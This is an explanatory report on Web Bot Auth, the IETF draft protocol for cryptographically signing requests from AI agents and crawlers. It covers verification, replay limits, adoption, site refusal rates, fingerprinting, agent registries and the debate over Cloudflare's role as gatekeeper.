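| Signature-Input | created: 1700000000 | When the agent signed |
| Signature-Input | expires: 1700011111 | When the signature stops being valid |
| Signature-Input | keyid: ba3e64== | The thumbprint of the key (a shortened placeholder) |
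| Signature-Input | tag: web-bot-auth | The purpose of the signature |
| Signature | abc== | The signature itself (also a placeholder) |

The times are in seconds since the start of 1970, so the agent signed at 22:13:20 UTC on 14 November 2023, and the signature expired at 01:18:31 the next morning.

"@authority" stands for the site's name. To sign the request, the agent's software writes a short text with three parts: the site's name (origin.example.com), the address in Signature-Agent, and a copy of everything in Signature-Input. It then signs that text with the private key, so nothing else in the request affects the signature.

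### How a site checks the signature

When the shop in the running-shoe example receives a signed request, it reads the three headers and can ignore any signature with a different tag. It then looks for a stored key that came from the address in Signature-Agent and has the right thumbprint. If it has none, it fetches the directory. Finally, it rebuilds the same short text from the request it received, checks the signature against that text and makes sure the signature has not expired.

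The shop needs no earlier contact or private arrangement with the operator.

The shop must search its stored keys by address and thumbprint together. If it searched by thumbprint alone, a forger could publish a key at forger.example and send one request from there, which would lead the shop to store the key. The forger could then sign a second request with the same key but give signer.example.com as its address. The shop would find the matching key and attribute the request to signer.example.com. The owner of that domain could not stop this by changing its keys, because the shop would never fetch the domain's directory.

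Fetching the directory is also risky, because the sender of the request chooses the address that the shop fetches. An attacker could name a private machine inside the shop's network, or a server that sends an enormous file. The draft advises sites to refuse private addresses and to limit the size of the file and the time they wait for it.

If the shop can't reach the directory and has no stored key, it can't tell whether the signature is genuine. The draft calls such a request "unverified" and distinguishes it from an invalid one, whose signature fails the check. It advises sites to treat "unverified" as one piece of evidence among others. A shop may refuse an unsigned request with an error message that asks for a signature. An agent that supports the protocol can then sign the request and try again.

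Many sites will never run these checks themselves, because a proxy, which receives requests on a site's behalf, can run them instead. Akamai, whose network delivers and protects other companies' websites, fetches the directory and checks the signature before the request reaches the site. Its customer then decides whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the agent. One proxy can use the same stored key for all its customers.

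In the earlier two-sided example, checking signatures was worthwhile for a site only if more than six operators signed. If the site's existing proxy includes the check at no extra charge, it is worthwhile even if only one operator signs.

A proxy can also prevent a site from checking the signature itself. If the proxy changes the site's name or another signed part of the request, the text the site writes out will no longer match the signature. The proxy then has to check the signature and send the result to the site through a channel the site trusts.

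### Copying a signature

The signature in the draft's example is valid for 11,111 seconds, just over three hours. It covers only the site's name, the key address and the signature's own settings. Anyone who sees the request can copy its three signature headers into a different request to origin.example.com, and the signature will pass until it expires. The new request can ask for any page, send data instead of fetching it, and contain anything in its body.

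HTTPS hides the headers from other people on the network, so the people most likely to see them are those with access to a proxy or to logs that record full headers. If someone with that access copies the headers from an agent's visit to a shoe page, they can send the shop requests that appear to come from the agent's operator for the next three hours. They would still need the customer's password to order from her account, but they could get past a rule that admits only signed agents. If they then tried stolen passwords, the shop would blame the operator.

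The copied headers would not work at another shop, because the signature covers the first shop's name. A dishonest site therefore can't reuse the signatures it receives to impersonate agents elsewhere.

The example meets the draft's minimum requirements, and its signature's lifetime is well below the recommended maximum of 24 hours. An operator that wants more protection can sign more of the request.

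| Additional signed part | What it prevents | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| @method | Turning a request to fetch a page into one that submits data | The observer can still fetch any page |
| @path | Using the signature on a different page | The observer can change the query string, the part of the address after the question mark |
| @query-param | Changing a chosen value in the query string | The operator must list each value it wants to protect |
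| @target-uri | Changing any part of the address, including the query string | The check fails if a proxy reorders the query string |
| Content-Digest | Changing the body, because this header contains a hash of it | The agent must have the whole body before it can send the request |

If the example signature also covered @method and @path, an observer could only fetch /path/to/resource again, perhaps with a different query string. For an order, an operator would want the signature to cover the method, the full address and the body. An observer could then only repeat the same order, though the shop might still send a second pair of shoes.

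A site can stop exact repeats of a request with a nonce, a value that the agent uses only once. The site records each nonce and refuses any request that reuses one, but this is hard to do reliably when many servers handle the site's requests. The draft leaves nonces optional.

A shorter signature lifetime is simpler. Cloudflare's 2025 sample code makes signatures that last five minutes. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that Cloudflare now suggests about one minute because it does not check for repeated nonces. The lifetime in the draft's example is about 185 times as long. But if the operator's clock runs 90 seconds slow, a one-minute signature has already expired when the agent sends it.

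Signing more of the request also uses more data. When an agent sends many requests over one connection, compression can replace a repeated signature with a short reference, but not if every signature is different. Meunier and Major reject this as a reason to reuse signatures, because a reused signature is a credential that an observer could copy.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key listed at the given address signed the covered parts of the request. According to the draft, the signature does not establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether it has permission for what it requests.

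The signature doesn't identify the operator, even though the key comes from the operator's own domain, because the shop still has to learn from another source who controls that domain. Google's agent, for example, signs as agent.bot.goog. A shop can connect that name to Google because Google's documentation gives it, but anyone could register a similar name and sign requests correctly. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Meta's crawler documentation did not mention signatures in late October.

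The key may also belong to a company that runs agents for many other companies. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, for example, signs browser traffic from its customers' agents with Amazon's key, although Amazon plans to offer each customer a separate key. Until then, a shop that blocks the key because one customer's agent misbehaved also blocks the other customers' agents.

The protocol doesn't cover the user, and the draft warns that a key tied to one person would let sites track that person. It also doesn't cover delegation. In one of the draft's examples, Alice's agent signs a request and passes it to a remote browser, which adds its own signature and sends the request to the site. By checking both signatures, the site can establish that the browser forwarded a request the agent had signed, but not whether the agent authorized the browser to act for it or what Alice asked for. *Websites pay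 for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare itself complained in November 2026 that sites see the agent but not the person behind it, and announced a coalition that will take the problem to standards bodies.

The draft provides no way to revoke a stolen key. The operator can only remove the key from its directory and wait for sites to fetch the new version. The sample directory lets sites keep a copy for a day, so a shop that fetched it just before the removal could accept the thief's requests for another 24 hours. Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only faster remedy. These limit how long a copied signature works, but a thief who has the private key can make new signatures.

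An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and start again at another. Removed telephone carriers can also return under new names, but they must at least file with the FCC and pay $100. An agent operator needs only a new domain, or sometimes just a new web address, because the draft also lets operators publish their keys at ordinary web addresses and counts each one as a separate identity. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, since they designed the protocol for honest operators that want sites to recognise them. DKIM has much the same limits, since it authenticates only a domain, which a spammer can replace. However, its signature covers the body of the message, which Web Bot Auth's usually does not.

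Web Bot Auth also has no equivalent of a DMARC policy, the kind of public statement that Ozment and Schechter recommended, so an operator has no standard way to announce that it signs all its requests. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, so an unsigned request under the name of Google's agent could be genuine or forged. The draft only warns that a site can infer nothing about the sender from an unsigned request.

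### From Cloudflare's proposal to an IETF draft

Meunier announced the first two drafts on an IETF mailing list on 15 April 2025. On 15 May, Cloudflare presented the idea to the public along with an alternative called mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol that secures HTTPS connections. A site normally uses it to prove its identity to the visitor, and with mutual TLS the visitor proves its identity too. If a site asks for a certificate, a person whose browser has none gets an error message they can't understand or skip. Cloudflare therefore proposed a signal that agents could send to show they had a certificate, so that sites would ask only them for one. It gave priority to signed requests because RFC 9421 was already a standard with working software, and because companies find it easier to add headers than to upgrade their TLS software.

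In July 2025 the IETF held a preparatory meeting. The agenda (IETF, 2025) lists speakers from Cloudflare, Google, OpenAI, the BBC and the web hosting company Vercel, so it included both senders and receivers of automated requests. The IETF formed a working group on 23 October 2025.

The group's charter, which appears in the IETF's *WG Action* (2025), covers search crawlers, web archivers, crawlers that collect training data, and AI agents that act for users. It excludes several things that a shop might want:

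- **End users.** The group will authenticate the agent but not the person it acts for.
- **Machine interfaces.** The protocol is for websites that mainly serve people. An agent that orders shoes through an interface built for software is outside the charter.
- **Reputation.** The group will not track how bots behave or rate them.
- **Bots that do not take part.** The group will not look for ways to tell unsigned bots from people.

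These limits leave less to agree on. MARID, the email working group that the IETF closed in 2004, failed partly because its members could not agree on what a record should contain. The Web Bot Auth group can finish its work without settling who deserves trust, but sites will then need another way to decide whom to trust.

The group has still fallen behind schedule. Its charter called for sending a finished protocol to the IETF's steering group, which approves standards, by April 2026 and operational advice by August 2026. Some participants had asked in November 2025 for a clearer definition of the problem first. The document history in the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) dates the group's first version of the protocol to 1 September 2026. The group had no document of its own before then, so it missed both dates. The September draft expires in March 2027 unless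 a new version replaces it, as is routine for IETF drafts.

As with DMARC, companies started using the protocol long before the standard was finished, and some now have to change what they built. Early versions put a single address in the Signature-Agent header, while the current draft requires a list of labeled addresses. Some operators still send the old form. Sites can choose whether to accept it, so the same signed request could pass at one site and fail at another.

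### Who signs and who checks

The main companies known to use the protocol in late 2026 are:

| Company | Role | Extent | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signs | All requests from Operator, its 2025 agent, and requests from ChatGPT agent | Cloudflare; Rijo |
| Google | Signs | Some requests from Google-Agent, as an experiment | Rijo |
| Amazon | Signs | Browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore | Rijo |
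| Meta | Signs | A small number of requests from its agent Muse and one of its crawlers | Rijo |
| Cloudflare | Checks | Its whole network, but operators must register their directories first | Rijo |
| Akamai | Checks | Requests to customers that use its bot protection | Akamai |
| DataDome | Checks | Meta's signed requests, for its own customers | Rijo |

Vercel and the online shopping platform Shopify have also added support, and Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes on the same method.

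These companies rely on signatures to different degrees. Google advises sites to keep checking IP addresses by default and to treat its signatures as extra evidence. Meta has announced nothing, but Jérôme Segura, who leads threat research at DataDome, noticed signatures on its requests from about 12 October 2026 and inferred that the company was testing them. Muse had not previously identified itself to sites. Segura saw the number of signed requests grow, but they were still so few that DataDome had to recognise most of Muse's visits by technical fingerprints.

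No company appears to have published the share of agent requests that carry a valid signature. Segura gave neither a count nor a percentage. The closest figure is from Arkose Labs, which found no verified identity disclosure in 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions it saw between July and September 2026. If Arkose counts a valid signature as verified disclosure, at most 2.3% of those sessions had one. The figure predates Meta's apparent test, and Arkose's customers may not be typical.

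The share could rise quickly if Meta and OpenAI signed all their agents' requests, because the two companies sent 89% of the agent requests that HUMAN Security saw in October. Meta signs few of its requests so far. OpenAI's 2025 statement covered only Operator, and the company has since launched another agent, called dots.

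## What an agent gains and loses by naming itself

A site that knows an agent's name can use it to refuse the agent, so operators deciding whether to sign their requests have to consider how sites treat agents that identify themselves. In October 2026, about one in five popular sites refused a visitor that used the name of ChatGPT's page fetcher but could not prove it. Operators seem to avoid most such refusals if they can prove their agent's name, but also if they label the agent as an ordinary browser.

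### One page under fifteen names

*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) measured how much the name alone matters. The researchers' software requested the same page within one or two minutes under fifteen names, including Chrome, Firefox, several AI agents and crawlers, two search engines and an unknown research bot. All the requests came from the same network and copied Chrome's technical details, so a site could tell them apart only by the User-Agent string.

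Pages also change on their own as sites rotate headlines and adverts. The software therefore fetched each page as Chrome at the start, at the end and at a random point in between. The first and last copies showed how much the page varied, and the middle one tested for false alarms. Simply comparing the text would have flagged 7.2% of sites when only Chrome visited and 7.7–8.9% for the AI names, so it could barely separate deliberate changes from ordinary ones. The calibrated method flagged 0.9% of sites when only Chrome visited, and it found 97% of the changes that the researchers planted on test pages.

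The researchers counted a refusal only if all three Chrome requests succeeded while the other request got an error, no answer or a block page. They started with the 10,000 most popular domains in the Tranco ranking, but only 6,648 returned a web page to Chrome. After they merged related domains and dropped failed tests, 4,705 sites remained.

Of those sites, 74% gave ChatGPT-User the same page as Chrome, 5% gave it an altered page, and 21% refused it. ChatGPT-User is the name OpenAI's software uses when it fetches a page for a user.

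| Name on the request | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered the page |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (third copy) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot, Google's search crawler | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| ClaudeBot, which collects training data | 27.8% | 4.1% |

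Sites refused Googlebot about as often as ChatGPT-User, so hostility to AI can't explain most of these refusals. Most sites want Google to list them, but they have good reason to turn away an impostor using its crawler's name. Fewer sites refused the unknown bot, perhaps because it wasn't impersonating a known company. Sites refused crawlers that collect training data more often, and this was also true of less popular sites. In a sample of 2,047 of those, about 20–22% refused training crawlers, while 8–11% refused agents that fetch pages for users.

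Cloudflare and Akamai served 49% of the popular sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals. Among sites behind Cloudflare, 27% refused ChatGPT-User but only 0.9% refused the unknown bot, which suggests a rule aimed at known AI names. The figures for sites behind Akamai were 45% and 32%, which suggests a broader rule against automation.

An operator could not have predicted most refusals from the sites' published policies. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away, but 88% of the refusals of user-directed fetchers came from sites whose owners had not used the file to ask those fetchers to stay away. The shopping agent from the running-shoe example would have been refused more often than average, since 29.3% of e-commerce sites refused such fetchers.

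A refusal can also mislead the user if the agent answers from the block page. Chen and colleagues had six AI models answer questions from 38 such pages, and nearly all the answers differed materially from those based on the real page. Text written only for AI visitors was much rarer. In the clearest case, a major news publisher included a bank's sponsored text in the page it served to visitors using any AI name, but not in the page it served to browsers or Googlebot.

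### What proof recovers

The researchers could copy the name Claude-User, but they could not send requests from the IP addresses that Anthropic publishes for it. They therefore used Anthropic's real fetcher to try 180 pages that sites had refused to serve when the researchers used the copied name. The fetcher retrieved 77% of them. It skipped another 14% because of robots.txt or a site's opt-out, and sites blocked only 2%.

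This is good evidence that most of the refusals were aimed at impostors. However, the real fetcher also ran on different software, so its address may not explain the whole difference. The researchers tested only one company's fetcher. They recommend signed requests because a developer without its own address range could prove its agent's name with them. Sites could plausibly treat a signature like a known address, but the researchers did not test signatures.

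The refusal rates also depend on where a request comes from. The figures in the table come from a university campus during one week in October. In smaller tests of home pages, sites refused ChatGPT-User 16.0% of the time from a home connection and 11.9% from an Australian data centre.

An agent that can't prove its name has a strong incentive to hide it. When the same software identified itself as Chrome instead of as an AI agent, 61% of the refusals disappeared on the campus network and 69% on the home connection. The incentive was even stronger for an agent running in a full copy of Chrome, which lost access to 19.3% of the sites it could otherwise reach when only its name changed to ChatGPT-User.

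### What operators disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent disclosed by default that it was an AI. Seven published a stable name and IP addresses that sites could check. Six used names like Chrome's and connected from home or local IP addresses, so their requests looked like a person's. Only ChatGPT agent signed its requests. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so some may disclose more than their documentation shows.

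More agents now sign their requests, beyond those of the large companies already described. WorkOS reports that Cloudflare's first group of recognised signed agents included Goose, from the payments company Block, as well as Browserbase and Anchor Browser, two services that run browsers for other companies' agents. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for AGI Agent* lists a key directory for an agent from AGI, Inc. that makes purchases for users. TollBit (2026) reports that Google's agent identifies itself by name and has published IP addresses, so sites can verify even its unsigned requests.

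Signing is still far from universal. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested seven agents in *FP-Agent* and named four that do not use Web Bot Auth: OpenAI's browser agent Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern. OpenAI signs requests from another of its agents but not from Atlas, which runs on the user's own computer and can look like the user's browser.

### Recognising agents that do not name themselves

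A site can try to recognise an agent without the agent's cooperation by fingerprinting it. The site collects details of the visitor's connection and browser, and sometimes of how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. It then compares these details with records of known agents.

Wang and colleagues collected about 1,000 visits from each of their seven agents and 546 from students. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents with older automation tools and ordinary browsers. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents with people and three traditional crawlers. Some results below are F1 scores, which combine false alarms and missed cases into one number, where 1 is perfect.

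| Study | Best result | Result with less evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | F1 of 0.999 from behaviour | F1 of about 0.8 from browser details alone |
| Fayolle and colleagues | 99.3% accuracy from all the evidence | 80.6% from network details alone |
| Kang and colleagues | 100% accuracy on complete sessions | F1 just above 0.6 after three requests |

The best results depend on controlled conditions. All three systems chose from a fixed list of visitors they had already seen, but a real site also receives new agents and new versions of old ones. When Wang and colleagues tested their system on an unfamiliar kind of task, its F1 score fell as low as 0.63 using behaviour alone, but stayed above 0.93 when browser details were added. The system also needed about a minute of activity to perform best, and by then a shop may have served the agent several pages.

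Agents running on users' own computers were the hardest to recognise because they shared the users' network addresses and often their browsers. Fayolle and colleagues could still identify them, mainly from browser details, but the human data they used for comparison came from only two computers. In Kang and colleagues' study, all 30 people used the same laptop. Neither study can therefore show how often a shop would mistake a real customer for an agent.

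Even rare mistakes would matter, because agents are still so few. By Packer's count, a million visitors would include about 560,000 people and 2,000 agents. A detector that caught every agent but mistook 1% of people for agents would flag 5,600 people and 2,000 agents. A shop that blocked every flagged visitor would turn away more people than agents.

Common defences had mixed results against these agents. Cloudflare's free tools fully blocked only one of the seven agents in Wang and colleagues' study, Meta's Manus, probably because it identified itself. Two of the agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested got past every defence, but one CAPTCHA stopped most of the others. Detectors will probably improve, but agents can also start to behave more like people. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their system could not recognise an agent that imitated a person perfectly.

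Even with a correct match, a shop may not know whom to contact about a bad order, since anyone can run software such as Browser Use.

### Testing for a model instead of a name

*Proof-of-Agentness*, an October 2026 proposal, is meant to let services built for AI agents keep out simple scripts, which can send junk requests far more cheaply than an agent can. The proposed test gives the visitor a report of several hundred words and asks a question that requires understanding it.

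Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per question. Two simple scripts got 21% and 4% right. The researchers also used behaviour to distinguish between agents, scripts and people, with an average accuracy of 95.8%, but only twelve people took part.

Passing the test shows only that a model helped with the answer. A script could buy one answer from a model and do everything else itself. The test also does not reveal who operates the agent, so a service that wants to hold someone responsible would still need a signature or other proof of identity.

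### When signing pays

The refusal rates can be used to estimate when signing is worthwhile for different operators. Let c be the yearly cost of signing and G the extra revenue if every relevant site accepted signatures. The critical mass, c / G, is the share of G that must be available before signing pays. The examples below use invented revenues and costs. They assume that every site is worth the same to the operator and that a signature recovers 77% of refusals, as it did for Anthropic's verified fetcher.

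Suppose a large vendor's agents generate $50 million a year and 17.7% of sites refuse them when they don't prove their identity, which is the rate for Claude-User. The possible gain from signing is $50 million × 0.177 × 0.77, or about $6.8 million. If signing costs $60,000, the critical mass is 0.9%. Acceptance by the sites behind either Cloudflare or Akamai would probably be enough.

A vendor that publishes its IP addresses may already have most of this gain, so signatures would add less. But signing would still pay for itself if it raised the vendor's revenue by just 0.12%. It could do that where an IP address is poor evidence of who is sending a request, such as when an agent shares a data centre with other companies' software.

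A small developer whose little-known agent names itself truthfully starts from the unknown bot's refusal rate of 5.7%. If the agent generates $200,000 a year, the possible gain from signing is $200,000 × 0.057 × 0.77, or about $8,800. Signing would cost $60,000, so it would lose money even if every site accepted signatures.

Hosting services can sign for their customers, as Amazon's does. If that cut the developer's cost to $3,000, the critical mass would be about 34%. That figure is probably optimistic, because sites already know Anthropic and may have reason to welcome its fetcher, while a signature from an unknown developer gives them only a name with no reputation.

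An agent that wants to pass as a person can run in a full browser under Chrome's name, which avoids the refusals that its own name would cause. Suppose it generates $1 million a year and would lose $193,000 of that by naming itself without proof, because 19.3% of sites would refuse it. If every site accepted signatures as proof, signing would recover 77% of this loss, but the agent would still lose about $44,000. Signing would cost another $6,000, so naming itself would cost the agent about $50,000 in total.

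The operator would therefore keep the disguise unless detection or legal trouble was likely to cost it more than $50,000 a year, or 5% of its revenue. Sites can increase that cost with better fingerprinting, and Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over Comet shows that a site may also take legal action. Signing becomes attractive to such an operator only if sites get better at detecting disguised agents and also admit more signed ones, because it has little reason to identify an agent that sites will still refuse.

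A program that tries stolen passwords would not gain from signing at any level of adoption, because no site would knowingly admit it.

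## Agent registries and the dispute over gatekeepers

A shop that checks the signature on an agent's request learns which address published the key, but it still has to decide whether to trust the operator at that address. Few shops can investigate thousands of operators, so several organisations have proposed lists and credentials that would do some of this vetting. Critics fear that whoever controls these lists will decide which agents can use the web. Some prefer anonymous credentials, which hide who runs an agent but still limit how many requests it can send.

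### Why a bad reputation is easy to escape

Banning an operator that causes trouble achieves little if the operator can return under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, studied communities in which members can easily take new names. They found that members can still cooperate if everyone treats newcomers poorly until they have "paid their dues". Established members then have something to lose, because after misbehaving they would have to start again as newcomers. However, this also penalizes honest newcomers, and Friedman and Resnick concluded that some such loss is unavoidable when people can choose whether their reputation follows them.

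Suppose an operator's agents earn $1,000 a month by following the rules of a group of shops. They could instead earn $5,000 in a month by buying up scarce shoes for resale, but the shops would then ban the operator's domain. A new domain costs $10. The operator would therefore earn $12,000 a year by following the rules, and 12 × $4,990, or $59,880, by breaking them every month under a new domain.

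Now suppose the shops refuse orders from every domain for its first four months. An operator that breaks the rules earns $5,000 in one month, pays $10 for a new domain and earns nothing for the next four months. It averages $998 a month, slightly less than it would earn honestly. In general, let g be the earnings from a month of abuse, f the price of a new name, k the number of months a newcomer must wait and h the monthly earnings from honest conduct. Abuse stops paying when

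(g − f) / (k + 1) < h.

The wait also costs each honest newcomer $4,000, or $2 million in total if 500 of them start in a year. The shops could drop the wait and get the same deterrent by charging slightly more than $4,000 for each new name. *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of lecture slides on the problem, calls distrust of newcomers inefficient and covers payment for identifiers as an alternative. A fee costs the newcomer as much as the wait does, but someone receives the money. A deposit that honest operators get back would cost them less.

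A lasting identity does not have to reveal a real name. Ford and Strauss, two researchers at MIT, argued that accountability usually fails online because people can discard their identities, rather than because they are anonymous. They proposed giving each person a single pseudonym at in-person gatherings. This scheme would be hard to apply to agent operators, since one person can set up many companies.

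### Agent cards and lists that anyone can publish

A registry can make names harder to replace if it checks operators before listing them. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a common format for registries. Guerreiro and Meunier work at Cloudflare, and Kirazci works at Amazon. Under their draft, each operator publishes a Signature Agent Card, a short file that describes its agent. A card for a shopping agent might include these fields:

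| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| client_name | Example Shopper | The agent's name |
| contacts | An email address | Where a site can send complaints |
| trigger | fetcher | A user prompted the request ("crawler" would mean that the software scans sites on its own) |
| rate-expectation | avg=10rps;max=100rps | 10 requests a second on average and 100 at most |
| rfc9309-compliance | User-Agent, Disallow | The robots.txt instructions that the agent follows |
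| jwks_uri | A web address | Where to find the operator's public keys |

Operators fill in their own cards and can leave any field blank, so a card proves little. But the shop can compare the card with the agent's conduct. If the card states a limit of 100 requests a second and the agent sends 500, the shop can see that the operator broke its commitment and knows where to complain.

A registry is a text file that lists the web addresses of cards. Its owner can keep it on GitHub or any other file server, and a shop can combine several registries, such as one for search crawlers and another for academic research. An owner that removes an agent can notify the shops that have asked for updates, and each shop then fetches the list again to confirm the removal. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke stolen keys, and these notices would partly make up for that, because shops could stop trusting a removed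 agent before their copies of its key directory expired.

The owner of each list decides which agents to admit and which to remove. The draft sets no criteria for either decision and provides no appeal, so a rejected operator must ask the same owner to reconsider or try another list. IANA, which keeps the official records of internet protocol codes, would keep a list of card fields. Designated experts would review proposals for new fields but would not decide which agents are listed. The May 2026 version, which was due to expire on 27 November, left its privacy section and the format for request rates unfinished.

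### Name services and portable credentials

The Agent Name Service, which Huang, Narajala and colleagues proposed in 2025, borrows from the DNS. A registration authority checks an agent before a certificate authority issues its certificate, and other software can then look the agent up by name. Whoever ran those authorities would control admission and could remove an agent by revoking its certificate. Unless they created a separate appeals body, the operator of a rejected agent would have to complain to the organisation that rejected it.

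The Decentralized Identity Foundation, a standards group, is developing a framework that depends less on any one registry. Its *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System), which the identity verification company Vouched donated in March 2026. KYA-OS gives an agent a decentralized identifier, a name that the agent can prove it controls with a private key. It also uses verifiable credentials, signed statements that any recipient can check.

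KYA-OS has three levels, so that companies can start with what they already have. The lowest works with existing login tokens. The next requires decentralized identifiers and adds credentials that an issuer can revoke. The highest adds permanent audit records.

A task force of several organisations writes the KYA-OS specification, but each issuer decides which agents get or lose its credentials, and each site decides which issuers to trust. The framework's announcement does not say who would hear appeals. This spreads control among more companies than a single list would, but each site then has to judge the issuers. A careless issuer could vouch for agents it does not know, as some telephone carriers have done for callers with caller ID.

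### How Cloudflare admits and removes agents

Cloudflare already keeps a list of approved agents and can enforce it across its network. It announced its signed-agents programme in August 2025, in Lee's *The age of agents*. To qualify, an agent had to take directions from end users, run on a service that signed its requests with Web Bot Auth, and follow Cloudflare's policy. The first agents on the list included ChatGPT agent and Cloudflare's Browser Rendering, a service that runs browsers for developers.

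On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare merged the programme into its older list of Verified bots. It now labels a bot "direct" if only the operator can send requests with it, and "intermediary" if many end users can. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* sets two conditions for entry:

- **Honest identification.** The operator must prove the bot's identity with a Web Bot Auth signature, a published list of IP addresses and a stable User-Agent string, or a DNS lookup that finds the domain name behind an IP address.
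- **Acceptable behaviour.** The bot must obey robots.txt and keep its request rate reasonable. Cloudflare must not have seen it attack sites or evade their owners' wishes.

Cloudflare's older *Verified Bots Policy* was harder on small operators. It required a bot to make more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains, so that it would show up in Cloudflare's traffic samples. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, a critical article, adds that Cloudflare removed entries whose traffic went quiet and restored them when it returned. The current conditions do not mention a minimum.

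Much of the admission process is now automated. Operators submit about seven times as many new bots a year as they did in 2023, according to Laxman's *BotBase for Operators*. Cloudflare's system checks that each bot is not a duplicate, that its User-Agent string is distinctive and that its proof of identity works. Staff review the applications the system flags.

Cloudflare can remove a bot if, for example, its traffic does not match its declared purpose. It may also remove all the bots of an organisation that repeatedly breaks the rules. That is a serious threat to a company with several well-known products, but a much smaller one to an operator that can reapply under a new name.

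Until August 2026, rejected applicants had no easy way to find out why. As Laxman explains, the dashboard now shows the reason and lets them correct and resubmit the application. Cloudflare also decides on resubmitted applications, and its rules don't mention an independent reviewer. An operator can still appeal to individual site owners, who make the final decision about their own traffic.

When Cloudflare removed Perplexity's bot from the list in 2025, it had collected and judged the evidence itself. Its customers had complained that Perplexity's crawlers ignored their instructions to stay away. Cloudflare tested this by setting up new domains that no search engine had indexed, forbidding all bots in their robots.txt files, and asking Perplexity's service about their contents. It concluded that Perplexity was using disguised crawlers. Perplexity responded that Cloudflare was "more flair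 than cloud", according to PC Gamer.

Cloudflare now plans to grade approved bots continuously. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules*, reports that the company will measure whether each bot obeys robots.txt and slows down when a site returns error 429 ("too many requests"). It will use the results to assign each bot to a trust band, and later let customers choose the lowest band they will accept. Cloudflare had given no date for this by mid-October. The bands would supply the reputation records that the IETF group left out of its work, but Cloudflare alone would control the formula.

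An intermediary's record combines the conduct of all its users, so one abusive customer could hurt everyone else. Rijo reports that Cloudflare has introduced a Hashed User ID to address this, a code that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. But if every site received the same code for a person, the sites could compare records and build the kind of profile Flanagan warns about.

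Approval does not guarantee entry either. Since 15 September 2026, the default settings for domains new to Cloudflare have blocked agents, but not search crawlers, on pages with adverts. Even a well-behaved agent threatens a site's income if it skips the adverts. Site owners can change the setting, but many leave defaults alone.

### How concentrated bot protection is

An operator rejected by one curator can turn to another, but this helps only if sites use the other curator's list. Zyte, which has an interest in the subject because it sells web scraping services, found a named anti-bot service on 18.5% of the landing pages it examined. Cloudflare's was far more common than any competitor's.

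| Provider | Share of anti-bot services found |
|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 75.9% |
| Imperva | 9.1% |
| Akamai | 7.7% |
| HUMAN (PerimeterX) | 5.0% |
| DataDome | 2.0% |
| Other | 0.3% |

Together, the two figures suggest that Cloudflare's bot protection covers about 14% of landing pages (0.185 × 0.759). The true share of pages with some protection is probably higher than 18.5%, because Zyte could not detect systems that companies had built themselves.

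*Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* (Hogg and Hwang, 2025) puts Cloudflare's share of the market for defence against bots and denial-of-service attacks at more than 82%. The paper also states that 82% of the web uses Cloudflare's bot detection, which cannot be right, because it puts Cloudflare's share of all websites at roughly 20%. Cloudflare dominates among sites that buy protection, but most sites don't use it.

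Hogg and Hwang's main objection, which does not depend on the exact share, is that Cloudflare alone maintains the list of AI bots that its customers can block with one click. They ask whether a crawler that competed with one of Cloudflare's partners might end up on that list. They wrote before the signed-agents programme began, and Fortune (2026) reports that Cloudflare now also offers users a permanent web address as an identity for their agents and a wallet from which those agents can pay. The company could therefore issue an agent's identity, grade its behaviour, handle its payments and block that agent's rivals. Hogg and Hwang present no case of Cloudflare abusing such a position, but outsiders would struggle to detect one.

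### Objections at the IETF

When the Web Bot Auth group met in Montréal on 4 November 2025, several participants doubted that sites should identify bots at all. According to minutes from the IETF (2025), Daniel Gillmor gave the example of Consumer Reports, a US organisation that tests products. It might want a bot to check what price a shop offers an anonymous customer, but if the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it a different price. Samuel Schlesinger found the example very compelling and said it would be a bad outcome if the group's work let a site block Consumer Reports.

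As Chen and colleagues found, a few sites do alter pages for named visitors, though an altered page need not contain an altered price.

Gillmor also expected the contest between disguised bots and detectors to continue whatever the group did, so that Web Bot Auth would mainly be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". Alissa Cooper agreed that commercial operators would manage, and wanted the group to focus on well-behaved independent operators with little money. The earlier estimates support this concern, since signing benefited the large vendor but not the small developer that paid the full cost.

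Cooper questioned whether a bot's identity matters except as a proxy for its behaviour, and called it a poor one. A famous company's agent may overload a site while an unknown student's agent follows every rule. Cloudflare itself has written that intent and behaviour matter more to sites than whether a visitor is human. But a site needs some identifier to track an agent's behaviour over time. Cooper's argument is therefore stronger against admitting agents because their names are well known than against using names to track them.

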